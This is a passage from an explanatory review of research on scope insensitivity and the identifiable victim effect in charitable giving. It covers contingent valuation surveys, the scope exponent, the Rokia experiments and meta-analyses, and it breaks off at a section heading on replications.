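# Scope insensitivity and the identifiable victim effect in models of human giving

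## What are scope insensitivity and the identifiable victim effect?

Scope insensitivity and the identifiable victim effect are patterns that psychologists and economists have reported in how people help strangers. Scope insensitivity means that the help people give, or the value they state for it, rises much less than proportionally with the number of people affected. For example, a donor might give $20 after reading that a flood has left 500 families homeless, but would have given only $22 if the figure had been 50,000. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific, identified victim than to an unidentified or statistical one. Someone might ignore a hospital's general appeal every year, then send $50 towards an operation for a girl named in the local paper.

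Scope insensitivity and the identifiable victim effect are separate claims, though people often confuse them. Scope insensitivity is about how help changes with the number in need, while the identifiable victim effect is about how it changes with what the donor knows about the recipient. A person could help in exact proportion to the number in need and still give more when shown a recipient's name and photograph.

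### Schelling's contrast

The modern discussion starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with a passage from the essay in which Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. The post office, he wrote, would be "swamped with nickels and dimes". He then imagined a report that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more people will die of preventable causes. Hardly anyone would donate in response. The people who would die in the hospital case are statistical victims, meaning that the donor knows them only as part of a number or a probability.

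Schelling was trying to work out how to value public spending that prevents deaths. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, credits the essay with the term "value of statistical life" and with the shift from valuing individual lives to valuing risks. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $50 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in that population is $5 million. This calculation doesn't require putting a price on any particular person's life. Schelling did not think a named individual's death could be treated this way, since it involves "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", a line that Hammitt and Treich (2007) also quote in *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*.

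But the girl and the hospitals differ in more than one way, as do identifiable and statistical victims in most real cases. In 1987 eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours in a well in Texas, and in the months after her rescue strangers sent her family over $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that similar sums spent on preventive care could have saved hundreds of children. The story illustrates the identifiable victim effect but is poor evidence for it, because "Baby Jessica" differed from those other children in at least four ways, which Jenni and Loewenstein list.

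Vividness is the obvious one. Television viewers saw the girl's picture, her tearful parents and the rescue as it happened.

Another difference is that Jessica was certain to die unless someone got her out, whereas any one child who misses preventive care will probably be fine. People tend to dislike a sure loss more than a gamble with the same average loss. For example, most would rather take a 50:50 chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for certain. If they treat deaths the same way, they will be more concerned about ten certain deaths than about a hazard that kills ten people on average.

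Another factor is the share of the group at risk, or "reference group", that will die without help. If 120 people are going to die in a plane crash this year, the reference group is the millions of people who fly. Once a particular plane has crashed, the reference group shrinks to the 120 on board, and the share rises to 100%. A single identified victim is the extreme case, one out of one. On this account, identified and statistical victims lie on a continuum, from a small risk spread across a whole population to certain death for everyone in a small group.

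The remaining difference is that people usually decide about an identified victim after the accident (*ex post*) and about statistical victims beforehand (*ex ante*). After an accident, it is hard to keep responsibility and blame out of the decision.

These factors are hard to separate. A victim who is certain to die makes up the whole of her own reference group, so certainty implies a high share. A high share does not imply certainty, since a whole town may be susceptible to a disease that kills few of the people who catch it. Jenni and Loewenstein therefore could not cross all four factors in one experiment and tried to vary them one at a time. To isolate the share, they described a road-safety program that would save 25 lives a year, either out of 50,000 traffic deaths nationally or out of the 25 deaths at a single interchange. Only the share shifted people's ratings in the same direction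 in both of their studies, though in the second the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They wondered whether "percentage of reference group saved effect" might be a more accurate name for the identifiable victim effect.

Loewenstein himself soon doubted that this was the full explanation. Donors who learn even a victim's name or age may be reacting to that detail, so Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, varied only whether the victim was *determined*, without giving donors any information about the victim. For example, the family that will receive a charity's next house is determined once the charity has chosen it. If the charity keeps the choice to itself, donors know no more about the family than they did before. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, distinguish a determined victim from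 an *identified* one, about whom the donor has some individuating detail such as a name or a picture. Researchers use "identifiable victim effect" for both, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

### Related patterns

The singularity effect is the tendency to help one identified victim more than a group of identified victims. Suppose an office collection for a colleague's sick daughter raises more than a collection for eight colleagues' sick children, even though each envelope shows a picture of every child it is for. Since donors can see all the children in both cases, a lack of identification cannot explain the difference.

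Compassion fade is a decline in feeling or help, not just a leveling off, as the number of victims grows. For example, a man might give $30 for one hungry child, $25 for two and $15 for eight. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) use the term for both the decline in donations and the decline in positive feeling that they think causes it, and suggest that both may begin with the second victim. If a study compares one victim with only one larger group, the same result can count as a singularity effect or as compassion fade. Researchers need at least three group sizes to distinguish a single drop after the first victim from a continuing decline.

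Psychophysical numbing is milder. Each additional life adds less value than the one before, just as each additional lamp adds less brightness to a room, but the total still rises. For example, a newspaper reader is shaken when a death toll goes from zero to one but barely notices when it goes from 87 to 88.

Proportion dominance is the tendency to give more weight to the share of an endangered group that is saved than to the number saved. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, compare ten deaths in a community of 200 with ten deaths among many millions. The number of deaths is the same, but the first case sounds far worse. Similarly, a donor showing proportion dominance would rather pay for a well that protects 90 of a village's 100 people than for one that protects 200 people in a town of 10,000.

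Numbing and proportion dominance are hard to distinguish in practice. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to merit a fixed amount of funding, for diseases with more or fewer potential victims. Someone who requires the treatment for the bigger disease to save more lives could be less sensitive to each life when the toll is large, or could want the treatment to save a decent fraction of the patients.

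Researchers use these labels inconsistently. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* notes that findings of greater compassion for one identified victim than for two, three or eight are often called either the "identifiable victim" or the "singularity" effect, and it classes them all as compassion fade. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* more carefully separates an identified victim effect from a victim number effect. The distinction matters because an experiment can change both identification and number at once. If an experimenter compares a photograph of one girl with a statistic about three million hungry people, a higher average gift to the girl cannot show which of the two mattered.

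### In need, helped, and the share between them

"The number of victims" can mean either how many people are in need or how many a gift would help. The share is the number helped divided by the number in need.

Suppose $20 buys medicine for four children. One year 1,000 children in a district need the medicine, and the next year 10,000 do. The number in need has grown tenfold, the gift still treats four children, and the share it covers has dropped from 0.4% to 0.04%. A donor who sends $20 in both years has ignored the number in need, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong, since her money bought the same thing at the same price. Had the medicine become ten times cheaper instead, her $20 would treat forty children, and complete indifference to that change would be more puzzling. (Even then it would not follow that she ought to send $200. She can now do ten times as much good without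 spending another cent.)

Västfjäll and colleagues give the example of a donation that can save a woman's life. In one version she is the only person in danger, and in the other 87 more people are in danger but the donation still saves only her, so the share of people helped falls from 100% to just over 1%. They expect people to give more in the first version. If they are right, donors are reacting to the number of people in need or to the share helped, because the donation achieves the same thing in both versions.

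In Kogut and Ritov's scenario, by contrast, a hospital needs 1,500,000 shekels (about $300,000 at the time) for a drug that will save either one sick child or a group of eight. In the group version, either all eight get the drug or none does. Full funding saves everyone in need in both versions and the total cost is the same, so a shekel given to the group goes towards eight lives instead of one. Giving less to the group here would be much harder to defend than giving the constant $20 for medicine.

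### The scope exponent

A compact way to describe how help responds to numbers is the formula

help = k × N^β

where N is the number of victims, k is the help given when N is 1, and β is the scope exponent. Multiplying the number of victims by ten multiplies help by 10^β, whatever the starting point. The table takes a donor who gives $10 for one victim and works out the gift for ten.

| β | Ten times as many victims multiplies help by | Gift for ten victims | Gift per victim | Pattern |
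|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $100.00 | $10.00 | Proportional |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | $15.85 | $1.58 | Strong scope insensitivity |
| 0 | 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 | Complete scope insensitivity |
| −0.1 | 0.79 | $7.94 | $0.79 | Compassion fade |

At β = 0.2 the donor gives more for ten people than for one, but each additional victim adds less. The first brings in $10, the second adds $1.49 and the tenth adds 33 cents, a pattern called psychophysical numbing. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, distinguish complete scope sensitivity, where N lives are worth N times one life, from consistency, where many lives are worth more than one. In the formula, complete sensitivity requires β = 1, and any β above zero is enough for consistency.

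Two observations are enough for a rough estimate of β, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the gifts divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the numbers of victims. The flood donor who would give $20 for 500 families and $22 for 50,000 has a β of about 0.02.

The formula also helps distinguish the claims. A photograph might raise k from $10 to $15 without changing β, which would be an identifiable victim effect with no change in scope sensitivity. But β depends on what N counts. If N is the number in need rather than the number helped, β may be near zero even for a sensible donor. A single β also assumes that every tenfold increase in N multiplies giving by the same factor. If giving drops between one victim and two and then stays flat, no value of β describes it well.

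### How researchers measure giving

In separate evaluation, each participant judges only one option, so one group reads about one child and another group reads about eight. In joint evaluation, each participant sees several options side by side. When researchers using separate evaluation find that people give less to eight children than to one, they are comparing the average donations of two groups. No individual has given less to eight children than to one, because no participant saw both options. Moche and colleagues note that the identifiable victim and singularity effects have appeared mostly under separate evaluation.

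Donations in experiments can be real or hypothetical, and Västfjäll and colleagues used both. In one study, students circled the amount they would be willing to give. In another, they had just earned 70 Swedish crowns in coins and could put some of them in an envelope for Save the Children. Hypothetical answers call for caution because they cost the participant nothing. With real donations, the stake limits how much participants can give. Small and Loewenstein gave people in public places around Pittsburgh five one-dollar bills for filling in a survey and then asked for a donation. Someone who would give $2 for one family could give at most $5 for ten, so her measured β could not exceed 0.4 however much she cared about the other nine.

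Researchers report the strength of an effect using several measures. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Partial eta squared is the proportion of the variation in answers that one factor accounts for, after excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors.

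Moche and colleagues asked some participants what they would give to a single child before asking what they would give to a group of twenty. The extra question raised the average stated gift to the group from about 47 to about 90. The partial eta squared was .015, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.25 and an *r* of about 0.12. The average nearly doubled, but the question accounted for only 1.5% of the variation because individual answers ranged so widely. This is a small effect by the usual rules of thumb, under which a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

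Formulas such as k × N^β are descriptive models of giving, which predict what people do. A normative model sets a standard for what people should do, such as valuing every life equally. Västfjäll and colleagues contrast that standard with prospect theory, a descriptive account of choice in which gaining two of something typically feels less than twice as good as gaining one. Descriptive models of giving often include an altruism weight, which multiplies another person's gain before it is added to the giver's own, or a term for warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving, regardless of what the gift achieves. Researchers choose values for these terms to match observed donations. Even if β = 0.2 fits a thousand donors well, that doesn't show that any of them would agree, on reflection, that the tenth child matters one-thirtieth as much as the first.

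## How much does willingness to help rise with the number of people?

In most studies people offer more help when more lives are at stake, but only a little more. The best-known evidence is a survey about birds. It used contingent valuation, in which economists ask people how much they would pay for something that isn't sold, such as clean air or the survival of a species.

### Birds, lakes and rescue equipment

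In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to price the damage with a contingent valuation survey, so it hired economists to examine whether such surveys are reliable. One of them, Kevin Boyle, later wrote that Exxon did not influence what they studied or how. Still, the company stood to pay less if the surveys proved unreliable.

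Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave shoppers in two Atlanta malls a questionnaire about ducks, geese and cranes that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. Companies could prevent the deaths by covering the ponds with wire nets. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The groups said they would pay an average of $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median answer was $25 in every group.

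Saving a hundred times as many birds therefore raised the average by a tenth, which gives a scope exponent (β) of about 0.02. Answers ranged from $0 to $1,550, so the averages are imprecise even with more than 280 people per group, and β could be anywhere from roughly −0.06 to 0.10. The results don't show whether people would pay slightly more for more birds, but they rule out anything near a proportional rise.

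The team discarded 29% of the 1,205 responses, mostly from people who gave no number or refused to pay on principle, for example because they thought the oil companies should pay. The team reached the same conclusion when it cleaned the data in other ways, but the number of unusable answers suggests that many shoppers found the question hard to take seriously.

Before the spill, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more tax to preserve the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than to preserve those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) objects that Kahneman never published a statistical test, and that his graph shows a difference of about 50%. That is more than a slight difference, but it is still small given how much larger Ontario is than Muskoka.

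In 1992 Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published a telephone survey that asked people what they would pay for public goods, some of which included others. One group of 66 people said what they would pay for better environmental services, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much of that should go to rescue equipment and personnel. Another 78 people started with disaster preparedness, and 74 were asked only about rescue equipment and personnel. The groups gave similar average amounts for the first good they were asked about: $136 for environmental services, $152 for preparedness and $123 for rescue equipment and personnel. But the group asked about rescue equipment and personnel last allotted it an average of only $14. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that the size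 of the cause mattered little.

Carson replies that the gap between $123 and $14 has nothing to do with scope. Someone who has committed $136 to a bundle of services has less money left and fewer unmet needs, so ordinary economics predicts a lower price for an item offered later. He also doubts that anyone who heard "environmental services" took it to include disaster preparedness. If they didn't, $136 and $152 are prices for two different things. In the remaining comparison, rescue equipment, the smaller good, did get less than preparedness, with a median of $25 against $50. Each group had fewer than 80 people, so I would not put much weight on this comparison in either direction.

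### What passing a scope test means

In an external scope test, researchers offer different amounts of a good to separate groups and check whether the group offered more is willing to pay more. Carson lists over 30 studies that passed such a test, on goods including acres of farmland, waiting times in Britain's health service and deaths in car accidents. He blames failed tests on small samples, poor design and surveys conducted in shopping malls or by telephone, where people give the questions little attention.

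He also thinks that respondents often doubt whether a large program will deliver. In a survey about Kentucky's horse farms, people valued preserving all of them less than preserving 75%, probably because they doubted that every farm could be saved. Such doubts could keep valuations flat or lower them as a program grows, even if people care about the additional farms.

Respondents can also consider what an increase would do, rather than assume that more is better. In a survey on California's Mono Lake, people put a value on three successive rises in the water level. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would topple many of the lake's famous mineral towers. However, these people saw all three levels, so the survey can't show what they would have said about one level alone.

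Carson accepts the bird survey as evidence of insensitivity, though he gives limited weight to a quick mall survey. He is more skeptical of a follow-up by David Schkade and John Payne, who had 87 people think aloud while answering the same bird questionnaire. Schkade and Payne found no significant effect of the number of birds. Carson points out that their test ignored the order of the three numbers of birds, and when he fitted a rising curve to the answers, the rise was statistically significant.

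But on Carson's own figures, willingness to pay only about doubles when the number of birds goes up a hundredfold, which is a β of roughly 0.15. Carson rejects the claim that β is zero, while a critic who finds the answers absurd usually objects that β is far below one, and both can be right about the same 87 people. Carson himself notes that this kind of test has no bearing on how large the difference should be.

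In 1993, a panel of experts advising the US government on these surveys asked for "adequate" responsiveness to scope, which many economists took to mean a statistically significant difference. *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2021) recounts that panel members later explained they had meant the response should be plausible in size, which no significance test can establish.

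Later counts of how many studies pass scope tests are also less favorable than Carson's. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) cites a 2017 review by Burrows and colleagues, which covered surveys on things people value without using, such as distant wilderness. Of the 59 studies, 27 failed an external scope test, including 7 of the 11 on forests.

The most recent meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025), suggests that some of these verdicts depend on the statistical method. It reanalyzed 51 studies that asked each respondent to say yes or no to a single price. A yes or no shows only whether the person's limit is above or below that price, so researchers need a statistical model to estimate the average limit. The studies allowed 52 comparisons between groups, nine on scope and the rest on other matters such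 as health risks and payment schedules. On the same data, 37% of the comparisons were significant at the 10% level with one common estimator and 73% with another. Five of the nine scope comparisons missed that level with the stricter estimator. Whitehead and colleagues warn against reading their results as a verdict on contingent valuation, and I would add that nine comparisons are too few for a verdict on scope.

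### How steep the rise is

The scope elasticity is more informative than the pass rate. It is the percentage change in willingness to pay divided by the percentage change in the amount of the good. An elasticity of 0.4 means that willingness to pay rises by about 4% when the amount of the good rises by 10%. If the formula help = k × N^β holds, the elasticity is β.

Economists do not expect an elasticity of one. At that elasticity, someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000, which is more than most people can spare. Dugstad and colleagues explain that standard assumptions about preferences allow any elasticity between zero and one, including values very close to zero. Burrows and colleagues treat anything below 0.2 as implausible. Dugstad and colleagues object that this threshold has no clear basis in theory or data. I think they are right, but without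 a threshold, economic theory provides very little basis for judging whether a response is too flat.

Whitehead and colleagues did not estimate elasticities, so these estimates come from individual surveys. Dugstad and colleagues asked Norwegians to choose between energy policies with different features and costs, and found elasticities between 0.13 and 0.58. Chung showed people nine minutes of immersive virtual reality or ordinary video, then asked what they would pay to protect 20% and 50% of the Amazon rainforest. The elasticity was 0.59 with virtual reality and 0.58 with video, so people would pay about 1.7 times as much to protect 2.5 times as much forest.

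Chung's figures are much higher than the bird survey's, but it's hard to know why. Each of his participants valued both programs, and a satellite view zoomed out to show the area that each would protect. Either feature could have made people more sensitive to the difference between the programs. Since no group read a plain text description, the experiment can't show that the pictures helped.

Some results also look proportional only because of how the data were analysed. If a researcher assumes that each extra unit of a good adds the same value, the elasticity comes out as exactly one whatever the respondents think. Dugstad and colleagues found that four of the ten environmental studies they reviewed had made this assumption.

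Other analysts have found that results that first look flat can show sensitivity to scope when analyzed more closely. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing insensitivity to scope in contingent valuation*, report that sensitivity improved when they accounted for how likely respondents thought the program was to deliver. Ojea and Loureiro (2011), in *Identifying the scope effect on a meta-analysis of biodiversity valuation studies*, conclude that biodiversity surveys are sensitive to scope overall, but the result depends on how the analyst measures the environmental change.

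### Numbers and shares

The bird questionnaire shows why the measure matters. Along with the numbers, shoppers read that the nets would save "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population. A shopper who looked only at the percentages might reasonably have thought that all three programs would make little difference, even though 200,000 birds sounds like far more than 2,000.

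This would be a case of proportion dominance, which doesn't always make people insensitive to numbers. In a population of fixed size, saving ten times as many birds also saves ten times the share, so someone who cared only about the share should still pay much more. The shoppers didn't, which suggests that they treated all small percentages as about the same.

The share of an endangered group that can be saved matters more when the group's size varies. In Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' question about medical funding, someone who looked only at the share would require a treatment to save ten times as many lives if the disease threatened ten times as many people. Dickert et al. (2015) argue in *Scope insensitivity* that people considering humanitarian aid may give more weight to the share than to the number.

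People sometimes judge a country's losses as a share of its population. By that measure, 1,000 deaths in a country of 10 million are equivalent to 4,000 in a country of 40 million. In the first of three studies in *One life of ours equals X lives of theirs*, Mata and Vaz (2026) found that some people treat such losses as equivalent.

The other two studies cast doubt on whether this is a fixed rule for valuing lives. People were more willing to equate one life with four when the exchange favored their own group than when it favored outsiders. In a war, they were more willing to do so on behalf of a country under attack than when both countries were victims. The population ratio was the same, so it can't explain these differences. People seem to use the proportion more readily when it supports the side they already favor.

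Mata and Vaz also found that people think this way more about collectives than about individuals. People were more willing to accept that 1,000 lives in the smaller country were equivalent to 4,000 in the larger one than that one life was equivalent to four. The ratio is the same, but a thousand deaths are perhaps easier to see as damage to a country than a single death is.

### Payments for human lives

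In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people to imagine that they were a UK government minister deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths from floods. The twelve projects, six in the UK and six abroad, would each save between one and about 10,900 people. Participants could spend up to £100,000 on each project, or nothing if they thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

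Participants allocated an average of £13,175 for one life in the UK, £2,972 per person for five lives, £721 per person for 32, and £7.04 per person for 10,812. The amounts abroad were similar, at £12,884 for one life and £6.33 per person for the largest group. Overall, participants spent somewhat more on projects at home (an average of £36,035, against £31,237 abroad), but the effect of the number of lives did not differ detectably between the two.

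The total amount rose with the number of people, even though the amount per person fell sharply. Multiplying the UK amounts per person by the number of people gives totals of about £14,900 for five people, £23,100 for 32 and £76,000 for 10,812. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler describe the rise as logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in lives adding about £13,800. The table compares the overall rise with those for birds and rainforest.

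| Source | Amount of the good multiplied by | Payment multiplied by | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desvousges and colleagues, birds | 100 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Schkade and Payne's birds, on Carson's curve | 100 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, lives in the UK | 10,812 | 5.8 | 0.19 |
| Chung, area of rainforest | 2.5 | about 1.7 | 0.58–0.59 |

The £100,000 cap makes the figure for lives less informative. Participants gave £13,175 for one person, so they could give at most 7.6 times as much for 10,812, and β could not have exceeded 0.22 over the whole range. The range from one life to 32 is a better test because only two or three people gave the maximum for any project in it. Over that range β was about 0.16, while the cap would have allowed up to 0.58, so participants could have responded more strongly than they did.

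It's less clear that the amounts measure how much participants valued the lives. Nobody told them what the projects cost, and they may have taken "£100,000 available" as a hint about a reasonable budget. A minister who thinks flood defenses cost about the same for a village as for a hamlet could give similar sums to both without valuing anyone less. The money was also imaginary, and Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler themselves recommend caution until someone repeats the task with a larger sample.

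### Brain responses to human lives

The same 25 people also read 200 headlines in a brain scanner. The researchers adapted the headlines from real events, and each one gave a number of people at risk, a country and a cause. Two seconds later, the participant learned whether the people had lived or died. The researchers mixed in 100 trials in which participants could lose credits, which were entries in a lottery for two £50 prizes.

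When more credits were at risk, activity rose in visual areas and in part of the frontal cortex. When more lives were at risk in the UK, activity rose in no region and fell in several, including an area around the right temporoparietal junction, which other researchers have linked to thinking about what other people experience. For lives abroad, the response in many regions was low for one person, higher for groups of two to 500, and low again for larger groups. Earlier theories had also proposed this inverted U, but Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler tested for it after seeing signs of it in the same data, so it needs confirmation more than the decline for UK lives does.

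They say the decline for UK lives is consistent with a "collapse of compassion". In the university's announcement of the research, *University of Sussex neuroscientists reveal limits of human compassion for global crises*, Harris (2026) also writes of a collapse but does not mention the payments, which rose.

Other results from the same experiment fit poorly with the idea of a collapse, in which people stop caring about large numbers of victims. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler examined three small brain regions that tend to respond when people see others in pain. In all three, the difference between the response to deaths and the response to survival grew with the number of victims. After the scan, participants also rated headlines about larger numbers as more upsetting than those about smaller numbers.

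The comparison with money is also imperfect, because participants stood to lose their own credits, while the headlines described past events they could do nothing about. A weaker response to a headline about 10,000 people might mean that readers feel less compassion or that they find a crowd harder to picture. The small sample was also narrow, with participants aged 20 to 37, nearly all British and mostly left-leaning. The researchers collected the data in 2019, before the pandemic filled the news with death tolls.

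The payments are the better guide to how much people actually decide to give. Like most of the surveys of public goods, they show amounts rising far less than proportionally but seldom falling. The drop from $80 to $78 in the bird survey is well within the noise. Average spending in the UK rose from £13,175 for one life to about £14,900 for five, even though a collapse of compassion might be expected to begin in that range. But none of these people were named or pictured, so the result doesn't show whether donors would give less to five identified victims than to one.

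## Does identifying a victim increase giving?

Early experiments found that people give more to an identified victim, in some cases more than twice as much. Most larger studies since then have found no difference, but a very large mailing in India found a big one.

### Victims who have already been chosen

The cleanest test comes from Small and Loewenstein, whose donors never learned who the victim was or anything personal about them. In their laboratory study, students at Carnegie Mellon University each received tokens worth $10, then drew a card that either let them keep the tokens or took them all away. Each student who kept the tokens could give some to a student who had lost theirs, known only by a number from 1 to 10. Donors drew that number from a bag before deciding how much to give in some sessions, and after deciding in the others.

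Donors who had already drawn a number gave an average of $3.42, compared with $2.12 for the other donors. About the same share of each group gave something (85% and 81%), so the difference was in how much donors gave. Of the donors who had drawn a number, 46% gave at least half their money, compared with 19% of the other donors.

Small and Loewenstein found that gifts didn't depend on the number drawn, which they checked because a donor who had just written down a 9 might have a larger figure in mind than one who had written a 2. A more serious concern is that they randomized whole sessions rather than individuals. Students in the same session share an experimenter and the mood of the room, so 76 gifts from a small number of sessions are weaker evidence than 76 independent ones. The significance test treated the gifts as independent, so its p-value (.02) is probably too low.

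The field study doesn't have this problem, because each person received one of two letters at random. The letters came from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, and described four families on its waiting list, including a single mother of four with a leaking roof. In one version, the charity had already chosen the family that would get the next house, and in the other, it would choose later. Neither version revealed which family it was. The 118 people who read the first version gave an average of $2.93 of their $5, and the 116 who read the second gave $2.33. In the first group, 69.5% of people gave something, compared with 56.9% in the second.

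This difference is smaller than in the laboratory (a *d* of about 0.26, against 0.60), and it only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. It might also arise because readers trust a charity less if it asks for money before it has picked a family. Small and Loewenstein showed the letters to another 42 students, who thought the money equally likely to reach a needy family under either wording. These students also reported similar sympathy for the family, which leaves the higher donations unexplained. But with about 21 students per version and no money at stake, this comparison could have detected only a large difference in sympathy.

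The evidence that merely choosing a victim raises giving consists of two modest results in the same direction. The later large replications used names and photographs, so they don't show whether these two results would hold up.

### Rokia and the famine statistics

The best-known evidence on names and photographs comes from four experiments in *Sympathy and callousness*. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic approached people on and around a university campus in Pennsylvania and paid them $5 for a survey about technology. The participants then read a letter inviting them to give some of the $5 to Save the Children.

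One version of the letter gave only statistics about hunger and displacement in Africa, such as the more than three million children short of food in Malawi and the 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food aid. The other had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing severe hunger, and a promise that any donation would go to her. The table gives the average gifts in the three experiments that tested whether the effect of Rokia's letter depends on how people think about it.

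| Experiment | Participants | Before deciding, they | Gift after statistics | Gift after Rokia's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 121 | read only the letter | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| | | also read about the identifiable victim effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| Study 3 | 159 | read only the letter | $1.14 | $2.38 |
| | | read the statistics along with Rokia's letter | – | $1.43 |
| Study 4 | 165 | answered arithmetic questions | $1.54 | $1.19 |
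| | | answered questions about feelings | $1.45 | $2.34 |

In Study 1, half the participants first read a short lesson on the identifiable victim effect. It contrasted the donations for "Baby Jessica" with the weak response to statistics on the thousands of children who would die in car accidents in the coming year. The lesson made giving more consistent by cutting the average gift to Rokia in half while barely changing the average gift from people shown statistics.

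The lesson said that people react "more strongly" to specific victims, and participants may have taken this to mean "too strongly". Study 2 tested this with 99 people, all of whom read the lesson. For half of them, it said instead that people react *less* strongly to statistics, which is the same fact with the emphasis reversed. The wording made no significant difference, and the average gift was between $1.00 and $1.43 in all four groups. With only about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect of the wording.

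In Study 3, some participants read the famine statistics as well as Rokia's letter. They gave an average of $1.43, well below the $2.38 from people who read only about Rokia, even though they had more reasons to give. The researchers think the statistics reminded donors of all the people their money wouldn't reach. They also accept that a gift to one girl may seem too small to matter when millions are hungry.

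Study 4 therefore kept the letters the same and used tasks meant to change how participants were thinking. Some worked out problems such as how far an object moves in 360 seconds at five feet per minute. Others wrote down what they felt on hearing a word such as "baby". Participants who had done calculations gave Rokia about half as much as those who had reported feelings. Among participants who read the statistics, gifts hardly differed between the two tasks.

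No group in Study 4 skipped both tasks, so the experiment alone can't show whether arithmetic lowered the gifts to Rokia or thinking about feelings raised them. The $2.34 from the feelings group is close to the $2.38 that Rokia's letter raised in Study 3 without any task, which suggests that the difference between the groups came mostly from arithmetic lowering gifts. However, this compares people from two different experiments.

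Rokia's letter raised about twice as much as the statistics in both Study 1 and Study 3, and in Study 1 the difference was large (*d* of roughly 0.9). But the two letters differ in more than identification and the number of victims. Donors who get Rokia's letter also read that their gift will change her life for the better, while donors who get the statistics read about a need but not about what $5 could do to meet it. A donor who wants to know what her money will achieve has a good reason to prefer Rokia's letter, whether or not it has a photograph.

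### What the pooled results show

In *The identifiable victim effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identification and helping, which means identification accounted for 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The correlation is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1, far below what the early experiments found.

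The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, and when the appeal asked for money or showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need. The appeal for Rokia had all of these features. But splitting 41 results by photograph, type of need, responsibility and type of request leaves few in each group, so some groups will look stronger by chance. The pattern is a reasonable hypothesis to test in new experiments, but it is a weak reason to discount experiments that don't find the effect.

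The average of .05 may also be too high. If journals publish small studies that find an effect and reject similar ones that don't, the published results will exaggerate the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed the same studies using several statistical models, which differed in whether they assumed publication bias and whether they assumed a real effect. The method gives more weight to the models that better predict the data.

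The combined estimate was r = .002, with a 95% interval from 0 to .004. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The evidence for publication bias was only moderate, but the conclusion doesn't depend solely on correcting for it. The three studies with the most statistical power all found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

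Correlations can make a large effect look small here, because very few people respond to most fundraising letters. Suppose 1% of people who get a standard letter donate, and 2% of people who get a letter about a named child. The donation rate has doubled, but the correlation is only about .04. An average correlation of .05 could therefore represent an increase that a fundraiser would be delighted with. The reanalyzed correlation of .002 is too small for that, because in the same example it means that the share of people who donate rises from 1% to about 1.04%.

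A 2022 review of 21 systematic reviews, covering 1,339 studies of charitable giving, is more favorable. It listed emphasizing individual beneficiaries among the four approaches with the most robust evidence, along with making donations visible, describing their impact, and offering tax deductions. It reported a correlation of .13 for identifiable victims, more than twice Lee and Feeley's figure and about 65 times the reanalyzed one.

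That number comes from a single 2019 meta-analysis of 47 results by Butts and colleagues, not from 1,339 studies. They studied compassion fade, comparing one identifiable victim with either statistics or several recipients. A study can therefore raise the average because donors prefer a named person to an unnamed one, or because they prefer one person to many. The number is useful for a charity choosing between a story about one child and a page of statistics, but it doesn't isolate the effect of identification.

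The reviewers ranked identifying a victim among the best-supported ways to increase giving, but they rated the certainty of every effect as low. One reason was that many of the reviews they drew on had neglected publication bias.

### Replications with hypothetical money

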